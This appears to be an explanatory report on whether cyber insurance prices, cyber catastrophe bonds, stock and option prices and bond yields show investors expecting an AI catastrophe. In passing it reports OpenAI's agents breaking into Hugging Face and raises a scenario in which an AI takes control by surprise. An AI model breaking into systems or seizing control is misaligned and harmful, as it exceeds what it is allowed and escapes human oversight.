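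Insurers can't reprice a policy until its year is up, but that delay can't explain much of the latest fall in prices, because Marsh's index tracks policies as customers renew them. All of the July-to-September renewals came after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, and most came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Insurers knew about both and still charged less than a year before. They might wait for claims to rise instead of acting on warnings, which would fit with prices falling until large losses force them up.

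Better defences may have helped. JPMorgan is one of the companies that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos to test their own systems, and Anthropic says the participants have found more than ten thousand critical flaws, which they are now fixing. Fixing flaws should reduce claims, but there is no measure of by how much, and attackers have AI as well. Włodzimierz Pyszczek of Marsh's Polish office told Rzeczpospolita's *Ceny polis na świecie nadal spadają* that cheaper cyber insurance does not mean the risk is falling. (As a broker, Marsh has an interest in customers thinking so.)

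Cheap capital could hide only a small increase in expected claims. As a rough example, suppose $60 of a $100 premium covers expected claims, $30 covers expenses and $10 is profit. The premium then falls to $96. If competition has wiped out the profit and expenses haven't changed, expected claims can be at most $66, or 10% more than before. A tenfold rise would take them to $600. An insurer might accept a small loss to keep its customers, but not one of that size.

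Premiums are fairly good evidence that insurers didn't expect claims to increase greatly over the following year. They are weak evidence about uninsured damage, losses above policy limits, or anything that happens after the policies expire. Dimon could be right that companies face much more danger even if insurers are right about their own claims.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds avoid some of these problems. An insurer sets up a special company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. Investors receive the return on those assets plus an extra amount, called the spread, for taking on the insurer's risk. For example, a bond that the insurer AXIS sold in 2023 paid 9.75% a year above a US Treasury money market fund, according to Insurance Journal (2023). If the insurer's cyber losses pass a threshold, it takes some or all of the investors' money to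 pay claims. The money is already set aside, so the payout doesn't depend on whether the investors can still pay.

Investors in these bonds generally want to cover only rare, extreme events. Most recent bonds therefore pay out only when the loss from a single event exceeds the threshold, according to the Geneva Association (2024), a research body for the insurance industry.

In the largest issue so far, Beazley raised $300 million in December 2025 with three classes of bond. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) lists their terms. The last column of the table shows the spread divided by the modelled loss, which is the average share of investors' money that a risk model predicts they will lose each year.

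| Class | Beazley's loss from one event | Chance of reaching the threshold in a year | Modelled yearly loss | Spread | Spread ÷ modelled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

An event that costs Beazley $1.2 billion would take all the money in classes B and C and half the money in class A. In a year without such an event, a class A investor with $100 earns $7 more than the safe return. Her average loss in the model is 82 cents, so she can expect to earn $6.18 more than the safe return.

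The spread puts an upper limit on the losses investors expected. Anyone who thought class A would lose more than 7% a year on average would have expected to do better with safe assets, and had no reason to buy. According to the model, an event that reaches the threshold costs investors about 84% of their money on average (0.82 ÷ 0.98). The buyers must therefore have put the chance of reaching it below about 8% a year (7 ÷ 0.84). Their real estimate was probably much lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the spread, because it also includes whatever they charged for taking the risk.

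That charge seems to have been high. Catastrophe bonds for property damage paid an average spread of 2.97 times the expected loss in 2025, according to AM Best. If investors had wanted only that multiple on class A, a spread of 7% would mean they expected to lose 2.4% a year, almost three times what the model predicted. But bonds that cover rarer events tend to have higher multiples, as Beazley's three classes show, so this comparison probably exaggerates investors' doubts about the model.

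They had some reason for doubt, because there have been very few extreme cyber events to test a model on. In late 2026, Beazley, the broker Gallagher Re and the reinsurer Munich Re extended their own model of extreme malware attacks to include losses at companies whose suppliers are hit. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* notes that policies differ widely in whether they pay for such losses, and that uncertainty about extreme cyber losses can discourage investment. Investors might also demand more for bearing a loss that would coincide with a fall in the stock market. A cyberattack that costs one insurer $1 billion might affect the stock market, whereas a hurricane in Florida rarely does.

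Investors became more comfortable with cyber bonds over time. Beazley paid between 10.5 and 11.3 times the expected loss on its 2024 bonds. Chubb, another insurer, paid 6.7 times in 2024 and 5.4 times in its next deal, which had a spread of 8.5% and a modelled loss of 1.57%, according to Artemis. AM Best thinks investors may be charging less for novelty, or Beazley and Chubb may have explained their business better. Artemis also reported ample reinsurance for cyber risks in January 2026. These changes came before Mythos, so they can't show how investors reacted to it.

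The bonds also don't cover many of the attacks that AI might make more common. If twenty separate attacks cost Beazley $100 million each, it would lose $2 billion, but bond investors would lose nothing because no single attack would reach even the $500 million threshold. The fund manager Man Group said in July that high thresholds and cover for single events should protect the existing cyber bonds from turbulence caused by Mythos, according to Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* (2026). Chubb's latest bond, however, adds up losses over a year, so an increase in medium-sized attacks could affect it.

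There were hardly any new prices for most of 2026. By September, no insurer had sold a cyber bond like those Beazley and Chubb issued the year before. The only cyber catastrophe bond Artemis had seen was a renewal by Hannover Re that covers cloud computing failures. Baker said the reason was that ordinary reinsurance was cheap, and that investors wanted to buy more such bonds than insurers wanted to issue. This suggests that investors didn't expect an imminent disaster, though they may have been counting on spreads as generous as before.

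Prices in the wider catastrophe-bond market are no substitute, because most of that market depends on hurricanes and other natural disasters. Evans (2026) reported in *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November* that spreads had continued to fall, but cyber bonds made up only about 2% of the market, which was worth almost $65 billion.

On November 23, Beazley returned with a new cyber bond, targeting $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). It is the first that can reasonably be compared with the bonds from before Mythos. If its multiples are well above those of December 2025 for a similar modelled loss, investors have probably become more worried about extreme hacking or less trusting of the model. But if the modelled loss has risen, the spread could rise while the multiple falls, so the comparison requires both the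 spread and the multiple.

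## The wider stock market and options

Amodei called for slower AI development on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the idea before US markets reopened on Monday. If their statements had convinced investors that a catastrophe was likely, shares of nearly every kind should have fallen, because a catastrophe would damage the whole economy. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, fell 0.5% that Monday.

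### What fell and what rose on September 14

That small fall was the average of much larger moves in opposite directions. An index of chipmakers' shares lost 5.9% on its worst day since July, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained 2% or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*. Nvidia closed down 3.3% and the memory-chip maker Micron about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The three worst performers in the S&P 500, all suppliers of AI hardware, each lost at least 12%.

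Chipmakers sell to the companies that rose. If AI development slows, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta can spend less on chips while their existing software and advertising businesses carry on, but the chipmakers lose sales. A catastrophe would hurt both groups, since Microsoft needs customers and electricity as much as Nvidia does. The pattern therefore fits a fear of fewer chip orders much better than a fear of catastrophe.

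An index of software shares rose 3.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). Software shares had fallen earlier in the year on fears of replacement by AI, so their rise also suggests that investors expected a slowdown, which would give those companies more time. Relief about competition from AI may also explain some of the rise in cybersecurity shares, but probably not all of it, since CrowdStrike's gain of 14% by the close was the largest in the S&P 500 and more than four times the software index's.

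Investors could learn from a call for a slowdown that people inside the labs are frightened, but also, more reassuringly, that they might do something about the danger. The two effects on share prices could partly cancel out. However, many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax that afternoon. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of an investment analytics firm, told the Wall Street Journal (in a report carried by Hindustan Times) that he expected no major slowdown while China was in the race. Art Hogan, a strategist at B. Riley Wealth, thought the news gave investors a good reason to take profits on chip shares, some of which had tripled that year.

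Some investors also worried about debt. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* quoted Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote asking who would pay for all the data centres if demand slowed, since the leases and loans would remain. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% in Tokyo. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which was bad news for its existing investors regardless of how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

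Oil and interest rates moved the market too. Saudi Arabia had closed an important pipeline after a drone attack, and oil approached $110 a barrel in the morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time since 2023, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. RTTNews thought the broad market mostly followed oil that day. The Nasdaq Composite was down 1.3% early on, then recovered more than half of that as oil fell back. Meta was down more than 1.4% in early trading but finished well up. The AI leaders' statements had been public since the weekend, so they don't easily explain a recovery during Monday's trading.

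Even if fear of a catastrophe had caused the whole fall in the index, the fall would be too small to tell us much. Suppose investors expected a survivable catastrophe to halve the index. A fall of 0.5% would then mean that they had raised its probability by

0.5% ÷ 50% = 1 percentage point.

But the S&P 500 rose 1.5% a week later, which STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026) attributed to cheaper oil, lower bond yields and a rally in chip shares. The index fell 0.8% on September 28 as yields rose again, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026). By the same formula, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen 3 percentage points and then risen 1.6. A real change of one point would be indistinguishable from the effect of ordinary daily moves.

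### Looking for AI shocks over twenty years

One way around this noise is to look for many days on which something shook AI companies but not the rest of the market. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) does this using daily prices from March 2004 to March 2024 for 15 companies listed in the United States, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, IBM, Tesla and Salesforce.

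She begins much as in an event study, by estimating how each share normally moves with the S&P 500 and with the other AI shares. The part of a day's move that this doesn't explain is that day's surprise. She divides each surprise by its expected size, which changes over time because markets have calm and turbulent periods, and squares the result. If a share's surprises are typically 2% and one day's surprise is 6% in either direction, the squared surprise is (6 ÷ 2)², or 9. The average squared surprise is 1.

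If the surprises were unrelated, a large one at IBM would not make a large one at Intel more likely. In fact their sizes are slightly correlated. The average correlation between the squared surprises is only 0.034, but with twenty years of data that is very unlikely to be chance. Campos-Martins explains it with a shared factor, f, which averages 1 and jumps on days when many AI shares make unusual moves. A share's variance, the expected square of its surprise, is multiplied by

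1 + s × (f − 1),

where s is the share's sensitivity to the factor. If s is 0.3 and f is 50, the multiplier is 15.7. The typical surprise is then about four times its usual size (the square root of 15.7).

An election or a pandemic would also make f jump, so she first estimates a factor shared by the AI shares and eleven funds that together cover every sector of the S&P 500. She removes its effect from the AI shares and looks for a shared factor in what is left. She repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

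The largest AI-specific shock came on April 22, 2016, when the AI shares rose 1.6% on average and the S&P 500 barely moved. The AI shares fell in 11 of the 20 largest shocks and rose in the other nine. Campos-Martins links the shocks to acquisitions, government policy and new products, such as the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in July 2020, but she says matching news is hard to find for many of the largest ones.

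Ordinary company news explains some of these dates better. Campos-Martins notes that one of the biggest shocks, before she removed those common to all sectors, came in 2004, when Salesforce fell 27% after a profit warning. The fifth-largest AI-specific shock was on July 25, 2013, the day after Facebook reported much higher advertising revenue than investors had expected. Its shares rose almost 30%, enough to account for most of the 2.1% average rise across the 14 companies then in the sample. None of the 20 dates is within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In her estimates, IBM and Cisco are the most sensitive to AI shocks, Nvidia is almost insensitive, and Salesforce and Tesla have zero sensitivity. She calls the zeros surprising and plans further checks.

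Even a perfected version would not measure the risk of catastrophe. Squaring removes the difference between good and bad news, so a breakthrough that doubles expected profits looks the same as a frightening accident. The step that removes shocks common to all sectors is a worse problem, because it would remove the shock from an AI catastrophe that threatened the whole economy. The method would work better on a day like September 14, when AI news moved some companies' shares up and others down, but it couldn't show whether investors were afraid.

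Polat, Cepni and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revolution and Crash Risks in Technology Stocks*, find that general and economic news about AI raises the risk of a crash in technology shares. They say uncertainty about AI amplifies that risk through investors' attention and fear of missing out. This sounds more like a bubble than like investors believing AI is dangerous.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

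Investors who are afraid of AI might buy AI shares rather than sell them. *Hedging the Singularity* models a singularity that leaves the typical household 25% poorer, because most of the gains go to people who own AI companies privately. The household can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet, so it buys listed AI shares as partial insurance. Chen calls this reason for buying a hedging motive.

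In the paper's main example, AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% after it. Total dividends rise by half, so AI companies' dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends grow to 1.2 times theirs. By coincidence, 3.2 is also roughly how many times more an extra dollar is worth to the poorer household, as calculated earlier.

Consider a claim on next year's dividend alone, which pays $1 if there is no singularity, and leave aside interest and ordinary growth. If the chance of a singularity is 1%, the AI claim is worth

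0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × 3.2 × $3.20 = $1.09.

The table compares it with a claim on other companies' dividends.

| | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment | $1.022 | $1.002 |
| Value to the household | $1.091 | $1.028 |
| Value if a fifth of singularities cause extinction | $1.071 | $1.020 |

The household pays about 9 cents more for the AI claim than it would if a singularity were impossible. About 2 cents of that comes from the higher average payment. The other 7 cents come from the household wanting the money most when a singularity has made it poorer, so most of the extra price is not a sign of confidence in AI.

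Extinction weakens the effect because nobody collects the dividend. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the AI claim's advantage over the other claim shrinks from 6.3 cents to 5.1. In the earlier comparison of two claims due on the same date, the risk of extinction cancelled. That result assumes extinction makes every other future less likely in the same proportion, but in Chen's model it replaces only futures with a singularity, where AI shares do best.

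That could in principle help an observer detect extinction risk, but different beliefs can produce almost the same prices. If the chance of a singularity is about 0.8% a year and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model trade at 21.2 times their dividends and other shares at 12.3 times. In the earlier example, where the chance was 1% a year and a fifth of singularities caused extinction, the ratios were 20.5 and 12.0. Both ratios differ by less than 4% between the two cases, although the risk of extinction is zero in the first and 0.2% a year in the second.

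There is little evidence that this motive has much effect on actual prices. Chen's paper notes that the Nasdaq has gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster earnings growth could explain part of the difference. February 2026 was a better test, because frightening essays about AI and mass unemployment were spreading online. If investors had wanted insurance against losing their jobs to AI, AI shares should have become more expensive relative to earnings. Instead, software services shares lost 20% in less than a month, according to a Reuters column by McGeever. Technology companies' forward earnings multiple was almost down to that of companies selling household basics. This counts against a strong hedging motive, though not decisively, since the technology sector includes many software companies that AI might replace.

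Under the model, AI shares would also fall if a singularity became less likely, or if the government promised to share the gains with households afterwards. Some of the fall in chip shares on September 14 could therefore have reflected investors' relief, although lost orders are a simpler explanation.

### How option prices give a distribution

A put option pays when an asset's price falls far enough, so its value depends more directly on bad outcomes than a share's does. It gives its holder the right to sell the asset at a fixed price, called the strike price. A put on an index with a strike price of 80 is worth $20 if the index ends at 60, and nothing if the index ends at 80 or above.

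The price of a single put depends on both the chance of a fall and its size. The economists Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that comparing puts at many strike prices separates the two. The table gives invented put prices for an index that stands at 100 and can end the year only at 40, 60, 80, 100 or 120, leaving aside interest.

| Strike price, or final index level | Price of a put at that strike | Risk-neutral probability of ending at that level |
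|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0 | 2% |
| 60 | $0.40 | 4% |
| 80 | $1.60 | 18% |
| 100 | $6.40 | 44% |
| 120 | $20.00 | 32% |

To find the probability of ending at 80, a trader can buy one put with a strike of 60 and one with a strike of 100, and sell two with a strike of 80. If the index ends at 80, the put with a strike of 100 pays $20 and the others pay nothing. At each of the other four levels, the payments add up to zero. If the index ends at 60, for example, the trader receives $40 from the put with a strike of 100 and owes $20 on each of the two puts she sold.

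The combination costs

$0.40 + $6.40 − 2 × $1.60 = $3.60.

Investors are therefore paying $3.60 to receive $20 only if the index ends at 80, which gives a risk-neutral probability of 3.60 ÷ 20, or 18%. The same calculation gives the probabilities for 40, 60 and 100, and the remaining 32% is the probability for 120. A real index can end at any level, so analysts draw a smooth curve through the prices of puts at closely spaced strikes and apply the same calculation along it.

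As with other risk-neutral probabilities, the 2% chance of a fall to 40 is probably higher than investors' real estimate. If investors spent 30% less in such a crash, spent the same as now in every other outcome, and had a risk aversion of 3, their real estimate would be about 0.7%.

### What option prices leave out

Most trading is in options that expire within weeks or months, and even the longest-dated exchange-traded index options last only a few years. Suppose investors believed there was a 10% chance, spread evenly over ten years, that an AI catastrophe would take the index to 40. The chance of it happening in the next three months would be about 0.26%, which would add 5 cents to the price of a three-month put with a strike of 60, before allowing for investors' dislike of risk. Investors who expect the danger to come from later, more capable systems would put the three-month chance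 even lower.

Options that pay only after a severe crash also trade rarely, so their prices are imprecise. If dealers in the example bought the put with a strike of 60 for 30 cents and sold it for 50 cents, the probability of ending at 40 could be from 1.5% to 2.5%. An error of 10 cents hardly matters for a put worth $6.40, but it is a quarter of this put's midpoint price of 40 cents.

Option prices can't show how far the index would fall below the lowest strike that trades. If nobody traded puts with strikes below 60, the other prices in the table would fit a 2% chance of ending at 40 and a 4% chance of ending at 60. They would fit equally well with a 0.67% chance of ending at zero and a 5.33% chance of ending at 60. A worried person and a sceptic could therefore look at the same prices and disagree about whether investors see any chance of a total loss.

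An option's price also doesn't depend on what causes a crash. On September 14, a trader might have bought puts because they were worried about the Saudi pipeline, the coming interest-rate decision, AI companies' debts or the end of the world. Comparing puts on chip shares with puts on the whole index would show where investors expected the worst falls, but not why, because fear of cancelled orders would raise the price of chip puts just as fear of dangerous AI would.

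### An estimate of disasters from ordinary data

*The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (Pindyck and Wang, 2009; published in an economics journal in 2013) estimates the risk over decades using market and economic data instead of options. The data cover the United States from 1947 to 2008 and include share returns, interest rates, investment and economic growth.

They assume that shocks arrive at random, and that each permanently destroys some of the country's capital, which they define broadly to include people's skills and companies' know-how. A formula gives the chance that a shock destroys at least a fraction L:

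chance = (1 − L)^α.

A higher α makes large losses rarer. Pindyck and Wang estimate that α is 23.17 and that 0.734 shocks occur per year, or one every 1.4 years. The average shock destroys only about 4% of capital. The yearly chance of losing 15% or more is

0.734 × 0.85^23.17 = 1.7%,

which implies a 57% chance of at least one such loss in 50 years.

These are meant to be real probabilities, unlike those from options. Pindyck and Wang also calculate what insurance against the shocks would cost, which shows how much the two kinds of probability can differ. Insurance against losses of 15% or more would cost about 1.9 times the average payout, and insurance against losses of 40% or more would cost about 5.6 times the average payout.

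The value of α determines how likely the largest disasters are, so it matters where it comes from. In the paper's equations it depends on three features of share returns: their variance, their skewness (how lopsided they are) and their excess kurtosis (how much more often extreme returns occur than on a bell curve). The equations combine to give

α = 4 × skewness ÷ (excess kurtosis × √variance),

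ignoring the minus sign on the skewness. The paper's figures are 0.1156, 0.1374 and 0.0211, and they do give 23.17. But a few extreme months, such as October 1987, have a large effect on kurtosis. If the true figure were twice as high, α would be about 11.6 and shocks would occur roughly once every 11 years.

| Yearly chance of a loss of at least | Published estimate | With excess kurtosis doubled |
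|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 33,000 |
| 99% | about 3 in 10⁴⁷ | about 6 in 10²⁵ |

The chance of a 15% loss barely changes, while the chance of a 50% loss rises almost 400-fold and the chance of a 99% loss rises more than 10²²-fold. The near-zero figures for the largest losses come from extending the curve far beyond anything in the data. Pindyck and Wang say that their data include no sudden loss of even 10% of capital, but the curve predicts about four such losses in 62 years and only a 2% chance of none. One reason for this mismatch may be that share prices can fall without any capital being lost, as they did in October 1987.

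The data couldn't rule out a separate danger that doesn't follow the curve. If there had also been a 0.1% chance each year of losing 99% of capital, the country would still have had a 94% chance of getting through those 62 years without such a loss, in which case the recorded drops in capital would look the same.

If investors had known about the danger, though, they would have demanded a higher return on shares. Shares earned about 6.6% a year more than safe assets in this period. With a risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar would be worth a million times as much after a 99% loss, so a chance of such a loss above about 7 in 100 million a year would push the extra return above 6.6%. With a risk aversion of 1, the limit is about 7 in 10,000. Pindyck and Wang estimate a risk aversion of about 3.1, but their estimate relies on the assumed curve. The data end in 2008, so none of these figures reflects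 what investors now believe about AI.

The economist Robin Hanson extended the curve to larger losses in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He found that it implied only a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of losing more than half of all capital in two centuries. He then tried an α of 6.27, which the economists Robert Barro and Tao Jin had estimated from actual falls in consumption of about 10% or more. That gave an 85% chance of losing half, but only a one in a million chance of losing 95%.

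The 85% is too high. Hanson seems to have kept the rate of 0.734 shocks a year, which Pindyck and Wang estimated for shocks that are mostly tiny. Combined with an α of 6.27, that rate implies a loss of 10% or more about every two and a half years. Pindyck and Wang cite a historical rate of about 3.8% a year for contractions of that size, and using it reduces the 85% to about 17%. The correction also makes a 95% loss less likely, so it supports Hanson's conclusion. Backus, Chernov and Martin likewise found that index options imply smaller chances of extreme outcomes than the historical record does.

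Hanson acknowledged that asset prices wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction, and that the largest disasters might not follow the same curve as small ones. But he asked how likely extinction could be if there was almost no chance of losing 95% of capital. That is a reasonable question about nuclear war or a pandemic, which could kill some, most or all people. The argument is weaker if, as some people expect, an AI would take control by surprise, with no partial collapse first.

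He also suggested that anyone who thinks huge disasters are more likely should expect to profit by buying options that pay off when one happens. But the far end of the curve covers losses of 95% over two centuries, and no exchange sells an option that would test that part of the curve.

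## What bond yields add

Exchange-traded options expire within a few years, so they are little help in judging a danger that may be ten or twenty years away. Government bonds last much longer, up to thirty years in the United States. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors would demand more interest on these long bonds if they expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

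A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The simplest kind makes one payment, such as $100 in ten years, and its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until then. At a price of $61.39, the yield is 5%. If the price rises to $61.98, the yield falls to 4.9%. Inflation reduces what the payment can buy, so the US Treasury also sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on TIPS is close to a real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

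### Why interest rates rather than share prices

AI could raise or lower share prices, because it affects how much profit companies earn, which ones earn it, and how heavily investors discount later payments. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer interest rates. A safe bond pays the same amount whichever companies profit, so its price depends only on how heavily investors discount that payment.

Both hope and fear about AI also raise interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow, while people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, and those who do can charge more.

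Suppose lenders want a real return of 2% a year when there is no danger. If there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies, a loan that promises $1.02 next year has only a 99% chance of being any use to the lender. To make up for that, it has to promise

$1.02 ÷ 0.99 = $1.03,

so the interest rate rises from 2% to about 3%. A 1% annual risk of extinction adds about one percentage point.

Economists describe the effect of growth with a formula called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is

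real interest rate = impatience + relative risk aversion × growth + yearly extinction risk,

where impatience is how much people prefer having something now just because it is sooner. In the example that Chow and colleagues give, impatience is 1% and risk aversion is 1, so growth of 1% a year means a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, their threshold for calling a beneficial AI "transformative", would mean a rate of 31%.

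The formula also shows why the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish growth from extinction risk. A rate of 3% could mean growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, or growth of 1% and a 1% risk. Under the same assumptions, a 10% chance of extinction over the next ten years adds about 1.1 points to the ten-year rate, while a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% for those ten years adds about 1.0 points. The effects are similar because another dollar would have little or no value in either case.

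A rise of one percentage point is hard to detect, because nobody can observe what the rate would be without AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for a larger effect in the blog post that became their paper. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, which they took to mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were radically wrong about it. The low rates are good evidence that investors weren't confidently expecting 30% growth, which would have pushed rates to unheard-of levels, but much weaker evidence that they didn't believe in a 10% chance of extinction. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026) discussed why interest rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

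The jump in the ten-year Treasury yield on September 14, 2026 isn't good evidence of such a belief either, because that yield includes expected inflation and oil was expensive that day.

### Evidence that growth raises rates

The June 2026 version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper compares many countries. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it finds that medium-term real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth and when growth later turns out to be faster. Earlier studies found only a modest link or a negative one, but they used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. Short-term rates are misleading here because central banks raise them to slow the economy, so high rates can accompany low growth.

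In the 2023 version, Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds where they could. These exist for the United States, Britain and a number of other countries. For a wider group, they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted professional forecasters' expectations of inflation over the same ten years, using a survey that covers 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk of government default, based on the price of insurance against it. They then checked whether real rates moved with growth forecasts. Because rates might have been affecting the forecasts, they also looked at bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. Real rates rose in response to these too.

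The evidence is better for small changes than for large ones. The American data in the 2023 version run from 1999 to 2022, which covers only two full non-overlapping decades, though data from other countries help. No country in the data expected growth near 30%, and as far as anyone knows, none had investors who took a danger of extinction seriously. For the claim about extinction, Chow and colleagues rely on theory and on earlier research that links people's saving to their risk of dying.

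Growth might also fail to raise rates in some cases. If people mainly care about having more than their neighbours, a boom that makes everyone richer won't make them feel richer, and they will keep saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" isn't one thing. Growth from new products, for example, might keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. Chow and colleagues note that the risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

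Uncertainty about growth is a more serious problem, because it lowers rates. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor save more in case it makes them poor. In the standard formula with a risk aversion of 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by 2 points. But if the typical error in people's growth forecasts also rises from 2 points to 10, the rate falls by 1.9 points. Investors would then want almost the same interest rate as before, even though their view of the future had changed a great deal.

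### Thirty release dates

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine how US government bond yields changed around the release of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Looking at changes lets them avoid the question of what the interest rate would be without AI. The sample has 30 release dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, and more than half of them fall in 2025. It ends before Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026.

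Andrews and Farboodi use two windows, one of 15 trading days on each side of a release and one of 30. These are very long for an event study, but outside experts often see a model before the public does. For example, METR, which tests AI systems, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early. Windows this long overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days, but the period has only about 800, so a typical day falls inside more than two of them. Andrews and Farboodi therefore assume that the effects of different releases add up. If a day comes three days after one release and ten days before another, they treat its change in yield as the sum of a typical "three days after" effect and a typical "ten days before" effect.

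Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A decline of that size would raise the price of a twenty-year bond by about 2%. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and was still there six weeks after it.

Andrews and Farboodi test in two ways whether chance could explain this. In the placebo test, they pick random dates, keeping the same number in each year, and repeat the calculation 5,000 times. In the time-shift test, they keep the real release dates but slide the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Unlike the placebo test, this preserves the way releases bunch together. But it requires a long stretch of data after each release, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

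Andrews and Farboodi also sort the releases by what each seems to have revealed about AI progress. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predict when the first general AI system will be announced. The median date moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases, which are labelled "faster", and later around the time of the other 13, which are labelled "slower". The table shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond at once.

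| Releases | Placebo test, 15 days each side | Placebo test, 30 days each side | Time-shift test, 15 days each side | Time-shift test, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all the releases together, only the placebo test with the shorter window passes the usual 5% threshold. Trying two windows also makes a chance finding more likely, so Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value, which raises it from 0.039 to 0.078. The results for the "faster" releases are stronger, with a doubled p-value of 0.014 in the placebo test.

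Finding a significant result for one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A better check is whether yields fell more when the Metaculus date moved closer by a larger amount. They did over the shorter window, with correlations of 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, which would rarely arise by chance. Over the longer window, the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance.

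Andrews and Farboodi tested whether something other than the AI releases could explain the result. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when frightened investors were buying government bonds. Leaving out any one release changed the result little, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. They also allowed for other economic news, and drew the placebo dates from central bank meetings, technology conferences and days of economic reports, in case AI companies time their releases around such events. The decline around "faster" releases remained significant for long-term bonds.

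There was much less sign of an effect on shares. The S&P 500 and Nvidia both moved about as they did around random dates, apart from brief periods early in the window. This is consistent with the earlier finding that shares with high exposure to AI beat those with low exposure around model releases, since some shares can beat others while the index doesn't move. It is also not strong evidence that shares were unaffected. In the earlier dividend formula, a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the required return would raise the price of a share trading at 25 times its dividend by 2.6%. An index that typically moves 1% a day will typically move about 8% over 61 trading days, so a 2.6% gain could go undetected even in an average over 30 overlapping windows.

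### What the falling yields would mean

Yields fell around AI releases, and they fell most around those that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. If faster AI progress had made investors more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. In the simple model, the fall means that investors expected less growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, and the model can't distinguish the two. Andrews and Farboodi considered greater uncertainty as another possible cause of the fall but found almost no sign of it.

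To put numbers on these beliefs, they compare ten-year TIPS with longer ones, up to twenty years. The comparison gives the interest rate for lending that starts ten years from now. It fell by about 0.098 points per release, compared with other dates. With a risk aversion of 2, the Ramsey rule turns that into a drop of

0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 points

in expected annual growth. If expected growth didn't change, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome must have fallen by the full 0.098 points.

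These figures cover the years after the next ten. A danger that everyone expected to be over within ten years would lower the prices of ten-year and twenty-year bonds by the same proportion, so the rate for the decade in between wouldn't change. Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years and Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade, so the 0.098 points are not evidence of whether investors agreed with either of them.

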